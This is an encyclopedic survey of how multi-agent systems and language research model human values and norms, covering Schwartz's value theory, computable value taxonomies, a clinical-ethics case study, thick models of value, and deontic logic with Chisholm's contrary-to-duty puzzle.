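# Human values and normative reasoning in multi-agent systems and language research

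## What are values and norms, and why do two research fields model them?

Human values are abstract ideas of what is desirable, such as fairness, security or freedom, that guide people's judgement across many situations. Researchers in two branches of computer science study how machines can work with them. One branch is concerned with multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous agents, software or human, act and affect one another. Researchers in this field represent values as formal structures and use them to choose rules and actions. Researchers in the other field, natural language, look for values in what people write and build programs that argue from them. Both fields take their idea of a value largely from psychology, and both have to connect values with norms, which are shared rules or expectations that oblige, permit or prohibit an action under stated conditions.

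Suppose a town is considering a ban on deliveries in its centre between ten at night and six in the morning, and asks residents for comments. A nurse who lives above the bakery writes that she needs her sleep. The baker replies that bread can't be ready at seven unless flour arrives by five. A third resident thinks the ban would hurt the small shops but not the supermarket on the ring road, and a fourth objects to the council telling businesses when to work at all. They hardly disagree about the facts, but they appeal to different values: health, livelihood, fairness and freedom. The council passes the ban, with an exception for emergencies, and the delivery companies' route-planning programs and a few driverless vans now have to follow it.

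The ban is a norm. Each comment reflects a value system, which is a set of values and their relative importance to a person or group (some models add an interpretation of each value). The nurse may well care about the baker's trade, but she puts rest higher. The vans, the planning programs and the people around them form a multi-agent system. The software in it needs normative reasoning, which means working out what is obligatory, permitted or prohibited, including what to do when norms conflict or someone has broken one. If a van arrives at eleven at night with insulin for the pharmacy, the wording of the ban may not settle whether this is an emergency, but the residents' reasons for wanting the ban might.

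In spring 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents about future energy policy, after earlier sustainable-energy projects had met public resistance. Residents chose among policy options and could write down their reasons. Liscio (2024) used their answers in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* to study how software can infer what people value.

### Schwartz's ten values

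*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act according to human values, and found that most of them base their understanding of "values" on the work of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are tied to emotion, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and one another. Schwartz (2022) adds that people seldom notice they are doing this, and become aware of their values mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another.

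He derives ten basic values from three requirements of human existence: individuals' biological needs, the demands of coordinated interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, since groups fall apart if members never restrain impulses that hurt others. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top, on the circle.

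| Value | Goal | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
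| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that may harm others or violate expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

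Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle share a motive and tend to support each other. For example, achievement and power support each other because success raises a person's standing, which makes further success easier. Values on opposite sides conflict. Power and achievement sit opposite benevolence and universalism because pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others. Wanting novelty likewise conflicts with respecting custom. These conflicts apply to single acts, and Schwartz notes that people do pursue competing values, but at different times and through different acts.

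Schwartz measures the importance of values by survey. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 items with short glosses, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)" for universalism. Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their own lives, from 7 (supremely important) through 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to their values). The scale has more positive ratings than negative ones because people regard most values as at least mildly important. A person's score for a value is the average of their ratings for its items; hedonism has three items and universalism has eight. Abstract questions do not suit everyone, so a second instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes 40 people and asks how much each resembles the respondent. One portrait shows a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents who say he resembles them score higher on power. Children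 as young as eleven can answer the questionnaire, which does not mention that its topic is values.

An experiment with 90 participants in Israel illustrates why the order of a person's values matters more than any single score. Each participant divided money with an unidentified partner and could cooperate by giving up a little so that the partner received the most. Among participants who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three combinations, between 35% and 43% did, so rating benevolence high made little difference when power was also rated high. The percentages are rough because the 90 participants were split into four groups, and Schwartz notes that such correlational studies cannot show that values caused the behaviour. A larger study of voters around Rome after the 2001 Italian election is consistent with this result. Voting for the centre-right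 correlated at −0.28 with universalism and 0.20 with security. These correlations are modest, but those for income, education, age and occupation were each below 0.08.

How universal the ten values are is open to dispute. Samples from 67 nations support the circular structure. In 18 countries, local researchers also added items that they thought the survey lacked, and the additions behaved like items for the existing ten values and revealed no eleventh. This is decent evidence, with a limit: the researchers extended Schwartz's list and assigned their additions to his categories in advance, which is easier on the theory than asking each culture to compose a list of its own. Schwartz himself grants that no test of completeness can be definitive. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, accept that the theory may exaggerate universality across cultures,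 yet still recommend it as a starting point, partly because of its empirical footing in many parts of the world. That seems a fair verdict, provided "starting point" means what it says. Liscio raises a more practical complaint, that general lists are too generic for applications and that experts drew them up without the people concerned. Neither sleep nor the survival of small shops is among the ten values, and somebody in the town hall would have to decide where each belongs. (Schwartz and colleagues published a finer list of nineteen values in 2012, and a scheme that language researchers use to label arguments has twenty categories.)

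The best-known alternative to Schwartz's theory in this literature is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues developed. It divides morality into five innate foundations, each pairing a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. The psychologists compare the foundations to taste receptors, whose signals combine into the flavours people experience. The theory is narrower than Schwartz's because it covers only judgements of right and wrong, leaving out desires such as pleasure and success. It also doesn't arrange its foundations in a circle that shows which are compatible and which conflict. It is most often associated with explaining political differences in the United States by how liberals and conservatives prioritise the foundations. McKinlay and colleagues found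 that only a minority of papers used it, and they attributed the wider use of Schwartz's theory to its empirical support and a structure that is easy to implement on a computer.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

Much of the research that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They propose separating the terms by level, with values as the most abstract. People form goals from their values in a particular context, and preferences are priorities among the options or outcomes at hand. In the town, fairness is a value, keeping the small shops open is a goal, and wanting the ban to start at midnight instead of ten is a preference. It is hard to infer people's values from their preferences, because someone who wants midnight may be thinking of fairness, freedom or the needs of a brother who drives a van.

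The difference becomes clear when a program has to act on an instruction. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites for a user, gave agents instructions of both sorts. A preference for vegan food corresponds directly to something the agent can select on the page. The agent has to interpret universalism before acting on it, because it could mean buying from a local business, picking an eco-friendly product or choosing the item that will last longest.

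Norms, unlike values, depend on what people expect of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth is a widespread habit but not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever they expected of their neighbours. The entry also describes an account based on accountability, in which a norm gives people standing to praise and blame one another. Somebody living alone on an island can value quiet, but a ban on night deliveries needs other people who expect compliance and object when they do not get it.

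Sileno and Zurek (2026) point out in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* that norms and values also call for different kinds of assessment. Conduct either complies with an applicable norm or violates it, but it promotes or demotes a value (serves it or works against it) by degrees. For example, the van either was in the centre at eleven or was not, but it could disturb the nurse a little or a lot. They warn against equating this contrast with the one between procedures and outcomes, because a norm can demand an outcome and people can value a procedure for its own sake.

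A norm, unlike a wall, does not physically stop the van. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes norms from physical constraints because an agent can violate a norm, may face a sanction for it, and may still choose to violate it if it gives priority to other goals. The agent, or its owner, would cite values to defend that choice. The driver with the insulin can argue that his delivery protects people's health, which is also the purpose of the ban. In Sileno and Zurek's model, newcomers to a group encounter its norms first, because norms take less effort to apply, and only later learn which values those norms are meant to promote. Values become important in hard cases, where someone has to judge whether the norm permits and forbids the right things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are harmful or inefficient, such as those that discriminate against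 women and minorities, so the existence of a norm is poor evidence that it serves the people living under it.

### What the two fields do with values

Multi-agent research uses values at two levels. At the level of the single agent, researchers try to make a program's choices fit the value system of the person it acts for. Liscio cites an agent that picks a data-sharing policy according to how its users rank privacy. At the level of the group, researchers use the members' values to select norms for the whole group. In normative multi-agent systems, norms explicitly influence the agents' behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) allows for norms that outsiders impose, norms that agents adopt themselves and norms that emerge from repeated interaction. Tzeng and Dignum think the group level is indispensable. They give the example of planners, developers, advocacy groups and residents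 negotiating a city's land-use plan, where aligning a system with any one of them would not resolve the conflict.

Language researchers start from the comments. They train programs to label a passage with the values it appeals to and, more recently, to write arguments that appeal to chosen values. The town would need both kinds of research, because its residents express their values in prose and a route planner can't use them until someone converts them into a form it can compute with. Liscio objects to avoiding this step by giving the software one fixed value system in advance, because such a system would probably reflect only a small and powerful part of the population.

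### Two senses of pluralism

"Pluralism" refers to two problems in this literature. In the first, people share a set of values but rank them differently. Liscio gives the example of debates over mask mandates during the pandemic, which set people who put freedom first against people who put safety first. A person who generally favours freedom might also put safety first while the virus is spreading. Some of the variation is systematic. Schwartz reports that, among roughly 35,000 respondents in 20 countries, older respondents tended to give more importance to tradition (a correlation of 0.33 with age) and less to stimulation (−0.37).

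*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this first sense into a model. It assumes that members of a society nearly agree on the grounding of their values, meaning what each value concretely and checkably refers to in a given setting, and then assigns every member to one of several value systems. Without this shared grounding, there would be little point in comparing rankings, but the assumption can fail. Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes its region and also brings jobs. One person defends it and another opposes it, both for the good of the community. The two might rank all their values identically, so changing their priorities would not resolve their disagreement.

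The second sense concerns the values themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts monists, who hold that there is one ultimate value, with pluralists, who hold that there are several and that none reduces to another or to a higher value. Pluralists need not be relativists, since they can think some value systems sounder than others. Pluralism also does not require people to disagree, because a councillor deciding alone would still have to weigh the nurse's sleep against the baker's trade. Pluralists support their view by pointing to the regret people can feel after a correct choice. If sleep and trade were amounts of one underlying good, whoever chose the larger amount would have nothing to regret.

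Some philosophers go further and say that certain values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* examines. James Griffin denies that this follows from pluralism, while other pluralists accept that some values have no common measure but maintain that people can still choose rationally. A programmer who gives each value a numerical weight and has the program add up the results assumes that enough of one value can make up for a loss in another. Sileno and Zurek allow for a partial ordering, a weaker structure in which some options rank above others and some pairs have no ranking. This fits the stronger forms of pluralism better, but a program that has to act still needs a way to choose between unranked options.

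## How can an abstract value be written so that a machine can check it?

Before a route planner can protect the nurse's sleep, somebody has to decide what counts as disturbing it. The planner can't measure "health", but if the town agrees that health there requires "no vehicle louder than 55 decibels outside her window between ten and six", the planner can check that. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) built a formal model around this step from a word to a measurement in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, and published a shorter conference version, *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024). They write a value as a branching structure that ends in tests, whereas other researchers write values as judgements of actions or as rewards for a learning program.

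### A taxonomy that ends in tests

The running example is uHelp, an app from a research institute in Barcelona that people use to find everyday help in their social network, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. A community of single parents wanted the app to be fair, meaning that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A second community, whose volunteers support older people, also wanted fairness. But the single parents' rule went against its values, because its older members were meant to feel free to ask without giving anything back. This community wanted its volunteers to share the work evenly.

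Osman and d'Inverno represent both readings in one value taxonomy, V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes of two kinds. Label nodes name a concept, such as "reciprocity", while property nodes state something a program can verify. E is a set of edges from more general concepts to more specific ones. I is a function that gives each node an importance or leaves its importance undefined. In the app's taxonomy, fairness branches into reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity then leads to "balanced give and take", and fair treatment to "balanced division of labour" and "fitting reward". Fitting reward stays abstract, with no property node beneath it, because no community had asked for it.

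The structure is a directed acyclic graph, so following its edges downwards never leads back to the starting node. Unlike in a tree, a node can have several parents. Equal treatment, for example, is a more specific form of both social justice and equality. Property nodes can only be leaves. If a property could have other properties beneath it, a program would need a way to verify that the higher property covered them, and somebody would have to decide whether a property's depth should affect its weight. Osman and d'Inverno present the restriction as a simplification that later work could relax.

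Three properties define fairness in the app. The first compares the number of times a member asked for help with the number of times they offered it, and the second compares requests with the number of times somebody chose them to help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app used the second property at first, but volunteers whom nobody chose lost the right to ask for help. The third property compares the actual distribution of tasks among volunteers with a perfectly even one, and holds when the difference is below a set threshold.

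A program needs only the properties, but Osman and d'Inverno include the labels because people need them in order to deliberate. The label lets the second community see that it is replacing one reading of fairness with another without giving up on fairness.

Both versions of the example misprint the give-and-take property as requests divided by offers being greater than 1. A member who asks ten times and offers once would pass, and one who does the opposite would fail, which is the reverse of what the single parents wanted. The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same error, although the definition of a taxonomy earlier in both papers has the inequality the right way round. The error is easy to fix, but a program would have checked the reversed property without detecting it. Only the person who writes the formula connects it to the phrase "balanced give and take", and Osman and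 d'Inverno give that job to engineers, after the people concerned have agreed on the concepts.

### Coherence and propagation

In the example, a node's importance runs from −1 (opposition) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (utmost importance). Few people can put a number on every node, so the model needs a way to fill in the missing ones. Osman and d'Inverno call a taxonomy coherent if every parent's importance is an aggregate of its children's, so a parent can't matter greatly when all its children matter little.

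The aggregating function must have three properties. Symmetry means that the order of the children makes no difference. Idempotence means that if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too. Monotonicity means that raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. If the children have importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, monotonicity means the parent's can't be lower than if all three were 0.2, in which case idempotence would make it 0.2. By the same reasoning, it can't be higher than 0.9. The parent's importance therefore always lies between the lowest and highest importance among its children, and mathematicians call a symmetric function with this property an averaging operator.

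Osman and d'Inverno use the ordinary mean, much as Schwartz averages survey items to score a value. However, they leave the choice open, and the median, minimum and maximum also meet their three conditions.

The algorithm can also use the mean to calculate a child's missing importance rating. If a parent has n children and only one is unrated, that child's rating is n times the parent's rating minus the sum of the other children's ratings. For example, if a parent is rated 0.6 and one of its two children is rated 0.9, the other child gets 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3. If several children are unrated, the algorithm divides the remainder equally among them, but it postpones this step if any of them has a rated descendant. If the parent is unrated, it gets the mean of its rated children's ratings, and any unrated children without rated descendants then get the same rating.

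Suppose that the known child stands at −0.5, because the community values fairness but opposes one reading of it. The rule gives the other child 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, on a scale that ends at 1. The definition of coherence excludes this, since it requires aggregates to stay on the scale, but the printed algorithm has no range check, so it assigns the number. Its coherence test also misses the error, because the mean of −0.5 and 1.7 is 0.6, the parent's rating. The algorithm ought to report that no coherent rating exists, because with one of two children at −0.5, the parent can reach at most 0.25. The problem can also occur without opposition, since with the parent at 0.6, any known child below 0.2 pushes the other past 1.

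A range check would fix the arithmetic, but it's less clear that the community has made a mistake. The volunteers who support older people might care deeply about fairness and therefore detest the idea that a frail neighbour must earn her help. A model that averages would then give fairness itself less importance because the volunteers detest one reading of it.

### Contexts, groups and the degree of alignment

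Osman and d'Inverno handle context by keeping the nodes and edges but replacing the importance function. A context is a set of properties, and it applies when they all hold. The table shows the importance that two communities give to the three properties in the example.

| What the program compares | Single parents, after revising their view | Volunteers supporting older people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with help offered | 0.8 | 0 |
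| Requests with times chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
| Spread of tasks with an even spread | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Values can change over time through a shared general taxonomy. A new community adds its reading of a value, which then stays available to everyone else. In the example, the single parents find the even-workload property this way and adopt it alongside their own. This allows more variation than Schwartz's theory, in which the structure of values is fixed and people differ only in the importance they give to each. Osman and d'Inverno defend the extra freedom with their fieldwork, in which they found that firefighters in Costa Rica held categorically different values from firefighters in Catalonia.

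A context removes a node by setting it to zero, which causes a small confusion because zero then means both "we are indifferent to this" and "this does not apply here". Only the first should lower an average. Osman and d'Inverno write that for the older people's community the upper nodes inherit 0.9 from the one property that matters. But their procedure calculates the averages before it hides the irrelevant branches, so fairness comes out as 0.45, the mean of 0 and 0.9.

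Every taxonomy belongs to an individual or a group, and a separate notation represents what one party believes another's values to be. A group's taxonomy need not match any member's, and the group can arrive at it in any way. For example, a company might dictate its robot's values, a hospital might elect a board, and the app's users might vote.

A program calculates a behaviour's degree of alignment with a value by multiplying the degree to which the behaviour satisfies each property by that property's importance, adding the products and dividing by the number of properties. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, a community satisfies the give-and-take property (importance 1) to degree 0.5 and the workload property (importance 0.5) to degree 0.9, so its alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

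Osman and d'Inverno call the formula a weighted average, but it divides by the number of properties instead of their total weight, so a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. Scores from communities with different weights are therefore not comparable. The taxonomy in the example also still contains the third property, with an importance of zero, and counting it lowers the score to about 0.32. Hiding irrelevant branches therefore changes the result, although the papers describe it as an optional aid to viewing.

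### The hospital case

The most serious attempt to use the model is at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, where doctors have worked with the same research institute. Medical ethics has four ready-made values: autonomy (respecting patients' informed choices), beneficence (doing them good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating patients fairly).

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (2024), started from a hospital protocol with five levels of treatment, from no limits at all to comfort care at the end of life. They began collecting cases in which doctors recorded the patient's condition, the action taken and its effect on each value. One patient was 73, chronically ill and likely to live less than six months. A doctor had a catheter placed in the patient's abdomen to improve comfort. The doctors who analysed the case judged that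 this promoted autonomy and beneficence but demoted non-maleficence and justice. The procedure also eased pain, cost money and did not comply with the treatment level the hospital had assigned. A program could detect the non-compliance from the protocol alone, but it would need groundings for the four values to reproduce the rest of the judgement.

Supplying those groundings proved hard. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024) spent several months discussing bioethical principles with three doctors for *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*. The paper treats beneficence and non-maleficence as matters of consequence, measured by comparing the patient before and after an action on criteria such as frailty, discomfort and independence in daily life. It treats autonomy and justice as matters of duty. For autonomy it sets three norms: inform the patient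 about the consequences of accepting or refusing treatment (unless the patient prefers not to know), respect the patient's wishes, and do not coerce or persuade. The medical team scores each norm 1 or 0 and the machine only adds up the scores, because a program would have to interpret consent forms and bedside conversations to work them out itself.

They found no norms for justice. Whether a treatment is just depends partly on what similar patients received, so it can't be judged from a description of one patient alone. The gap is awkward because all three doctors whom Osman and d'Inverno consulted ranked justice as the most important of the four values at their hospital.

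Language models seem to share that ranking, at least in name. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts among the same four values, and justice ranked highest across all of them. The models mostly treated justice as equal distribution of resources, and less often as distribution according to need or equity. The Barcelona doctors spoke of distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly, which could mean any of these. Two systems could both rank justice first and still give the last dose of a drug to different patients. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tags each option in a clinical dilemma as promoting or violating the four values, based on a short definition of each value rather than the measurable property Osman and d'Inverno would want.

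Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concluded that asking doctors for formulas was too slow, so they designed a questionnaire to collect judgments on cases instead. They planned to turn 75 real cases into 150 synthetic ones and recruit ten doctors and nurses. One participant would predict how an action changes a patient's condition. Three others, who would not see the diagnosis, would judge whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each value. A search program would then look for a short arithmetic formula that reproduces their answers, with a penalty for complexity. The paper reports no results. Even if the search succeeds, the formula will describe how ten people at one hospital judge cases. That would be more informative than a label, but it would not define beneficence.

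A year later, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, described an algorithm that learns clinicians' judgements from labelled cases by regression and then recommends actions. It keeps every action on the Pareto front rather than averaging the four values. An action is on the front if no alternative is better on one value and at least as good on the others. The clinician chooses among these actions, and the choice becomes an obligation in the protocol for patients in the same condition. Testing the effect on the hospital's own protocols was still future work in May 2025. *Medical Protocols*, a web page from VALAWAI, the EU-funded project behind this research, describes a planned tool that would give staff feedback on actions they are considering. None of these publications reports a clinician using such a tool with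 a patient.

### Can properties and averages capture duties and conflicts?

Osman and d'Inverno argue that checking properties of the world need not mean judging conduct purely by its results. A property can also concern the action itself, for example whether it is permitted, so "lying is never acceptable" can be a leaf like any other. They are right that a property can express a prohibition, but when the program adds up the scores, good results on other properties can make up for breaking it.

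In their hospital research, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a duty-based value as one that an action either respects or fails to respect, whatever its consequences, but the formula they suggest for autonomy is a weighted sum of three norms. If the norms have equal weights, a doctor who informs a patient fully, pressures her into consenting and then follows the wish she finally expresses scores two out of three for autonomy. Taking the minimum would give zero, and the minimum satisfies all of Osman and d'Inverno's conditions on importance as well as the mean does. A program could also discard forbidden actions before it scores anything. The model can therefore represent duties, but whoever implements it has to deliberately choose a method that enforces them.

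Values with no common measure are harder to handle in a model that averages. Osman and d'Inverno allow people to give a partial order instead of numbers, but then suggest translating it into numbers, which are easier to compute with. Any such translation ranks every pair of items or treats them as tied, including pairs that people had declined to rank.

The model partly avoids this problem. A value system in it consists of several taxonomies, which need not share a root, so a program can report alignment with fairness and alignment with health separately. The Pareto front also keeps the four medical values separate, but it often leaves the decision unmade. If withholding the catheter from the 73-year-old would have left all four values unaffected, neither option beats the other on every value, so both stay on the front and the doctor still has to choose. That seems the right place for a program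 to stop if the values have no common measure. *Moral craft* (2025), an article on value pluralism in healthcare, warns against oversimplified ethical frameworks and asks institutions to attend to the "moral residue" that remains after a decision. Unlike a single average, four separate scores at least keep a record of what the doctor gave up.

Tzeng and Dignum's polluting factory tests a different part of the model. A list of ranked labels can't represent the dispute between its defender and its opponent, who both appeal to the good of the community, but a taxonomy can. Suppose that both rate the good of the community at 0.6 and that it has two children, secure jobs and clean air. The defender rates jobs at 0.9 and air at 0.3, and the opponent does the reverse, so both taxonomies are coherent. If the factory satisfies the jobs property to degree 0.8 and the air property to degree −0.8, its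 alignment is (0.72 − 0.24) / 2 = 0.24 for the defender and −0.24 for the opponent. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

The model works best in a case like this, where it shows two people who agree on a value exactly where they disagree about applying it. It doesn't help decide who is right. Averaging their two taxonomies gives the factory a score of zero, the same as a factory that employs nobody and emits nothing, and neither person thinks the two factories are equivalent. The example also assumes that both people accept the same two properties. If one counts only the town as the community and the other includes the villages downwind, they need different tests for clean air, and adjusting the weights will not make them agree.

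### Thick models of value

Osman and d'Inverno stay neutral about what a value is, so their definition would let an engineer ground friendship in minutes spent on an app. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think this kind of neutrality is a mistake. They call for "thick models of value", representations that restrict what may count as a value or a norm and record how values connect with reasons and social practices. They directly criticize preferences and free text, the two most common ways of telling an AI system what people want.

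A preference records that somebody chose A over B, but the choice could reflect a value, an impulse, an addiction or pressure from others. Someone who puts career before family looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or fear of disapproval. Preferences also leave out reasons. Two groups may disagree about free speech because one is thinking of the search for truth and the other of human dignity. They could debate those reasons, but a pair of opposite rankings omits them and makes the disagreement look like a difference in taste. Finally, preferences are poorly suited to describing practices such as applauding or bowing, which express appreciation or respect because a community treats them that way. Economists have proposed corrections, such as excluding choices made under addiction, but Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what to exclude already requires a view about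 what is good for people.

Free text, such as the written principles that AI companies give their models, can express reasons but doesn't specify how they fit together. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks an AI model for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could reasonably conclude that it should give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts. If it chooses badly, its developers can't easily tell which principle it misread, and adding "but be safe" may have unforeseen effects. Free text also allows slogans such as "family values", which might express a considered view about children's welfare or simply signal membership of a political camp.

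The structure they propose comes in four forms, which they expect designers to combine:

- A model can limit what a value may be about, for example by admitting only what is part of living well and excluding mere means such as acquiring wealth.
- It can require a link to practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community actually accepts it.
- It can apply a test of fitness. Honesty passes because it stays useful across many people and situations, and a norm passes if nobody could reasonably reject it.
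- It can require that a new value improve on an old one. Somebody torn between honesty and tact might arrive at respect for the other person, which explains when each should take priority.

Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without dictating what they say. The comparison slightly overstates the filter's neutrality. A filter that removes the pursuit of wealth would discard an answer that Schwartz's questionnaire counts towards power, one of his ten values, and it would not seem neutral to people who see wealth as more than a means.

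In its comparison of the three approaches, *Full-Stack Alignment* describes the computability of thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The most developed is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up attending to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether somebody who moves from one such value to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgements form the edges of a graph, from which an algorithm picks the group's wisest values. In a representative sample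 of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wiser.

The edges in a moral graph mean something different from those in a value taxonomy, although the two structures look alike. Edges in the taxonomy lead from a concept to narrower versions of it and finally to a test. An edge in the moral graph leads from one value to another that people consider wiser in a given situation, and both values are still phrases in English. A person or another language model has to interpret the winning value's phrase to check whether a chatbot's reply respects it, and Edelman and colleagues found that interpretation was the weak point of free text.

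## What does normative reasoning add to a list of values?

Even if the town's residents agreed on a ranking, with health first, then livelihood, fairness and freedom, the baker's driver still wouldn't know whether to bring the flour at five. A ranking only matters when values conflict. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* that whether they do depends on both the action and the circumstances. Someone who values frugality and quality has to choose between them when a flimsy plastic table costs $100 and a sturdy wooden one $200. If the shop halves the price of the wooden table, buying it promotes both values. Likewise, the flour delivery brings livelihood into conflict with health if the van wakes the nurse, but not if she is working a night shift.

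A driver could work this out afresh each night, but the nurse couldn't rely on the result. Two drivers with the same ranking might judge the noise differently, and she would have to predict both judgements before she could plan to sleep. The ban removes that need by specifying who must comply (delivery drivers), when (between ten and six) and what they must not do (enter the centre). The council can also fine drivers who break it. Residents can then form expectations about drivers without knowing their values.

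### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes such rules precise enough for a program to reason with. Its deontic operators are O for "obligatory", P for "permitted" and F for "forbidden", and any one of them is enough to define the other two:

- Fp = O¬p: p is forbidden if not-p is obligatory.
- Pp = ¬O¬p: p is permitted if not-p is not obligatory.

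Under this definition, drivers may do anything that no rule forbids. This leaves out permissions like the ban's exception for emergencies, which overrides a prohibition that would otherwise apply.

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, has two principles that cause problems later. The first is that if p is obligatory, and it is obligatory that p implies q, then q is obligatory. The second is that obligations cannot conflict, which *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) writes as ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Rules in real rulebooks can easily conflict. If the town bans vans at night while a health authority requires them to deliver insulin within two hours, a driver can be subject to both rules at once. Standard deontic logic treats the pair as a contradiction and offers no way to choose between them.

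### Chisholm's puzzle

A worse problem arises even when the rules seem to be in perfect order. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, about whom four things are true:

1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when somebody has done wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives everyday examples, such as apologising to a friend one has hurt or paying a fine on an overdue library book. A machine that follows norms needs to handle these obligations, because people and machines will break rules and somebody has to know what to do afterwards.

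Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". A natural translation of the four sentences is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two give Ot, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. The last two give O¬t, so he ought not to. Standard deontic logic rules out having both obligations, although, as *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) remarks, the four sentences seem perfectly compatible. Classical logic also allows any conclusion to follow from a contradiction, so a program reasoning this way could infer any obligation for Jones, even one unrelated to his neighbours.

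Changing the translation doesn't help much. If the second sentence becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones does not go, because a plain logical conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og. Either way, the translated sentence adds no information, although the original did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the translated sentences in many such systems either contradict each other or lose their independence.

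The problem comes from how the standard system defines O. Something is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world, where everybody does what they should. Jones helps his neighbours in all of these worlds, so we can't use them to work out what he should do once he has stayed at home.

One response is to attach times to obligations. Once it is too late for Jones to leave, his duty to announce his arrival lapses, and only the duty not to mislead his neighbours remains. In Forrester's paradox, one ought not to kill, but a person who does kill ought to kill gently. Attaching times doesn't work there, because the killing and its gentleness happen at the same moment. Another response is to introduce a special conditional obligation, based on what is best among the worlds where Jones stays at home. José Carmo and Andrew Jones published a well-known logic for contrary-to-duty obligations in 1997.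 Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen described a conflict between some of its conditions in 2017, and Carmo and Jones published a revision in 2022. Logicians are still working on the problem, for example in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026).

### Defeasible rules and priorities

Many programs use defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless other information overrides them. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a dog, Fido, whom you ought not to kill unless he is attacking a child, in which case you ought to. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so the prohibition would still hold during the attack and conflict with the new obligation. With defeasible rules, the more specific rule can override the general one.

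Suppose the town has three rules, of which the second takes priority over the first:

- r1: at night, entering the centre is forbidden.
- r2: at night, entering the centre with urgent medicine is permitted.
- r3: a van in the centre at night must switch off its engine while unloading.

A van arrives at eleven with insulin. A program would reason as follows:

1. The facts satisfy the conditions of r1 and r2.
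2. Their conclusions conflict, because "forbidden" means "not permitted".
3. Since r2 has priority, the program withdraws the conclusion of r1, and the van may enter.
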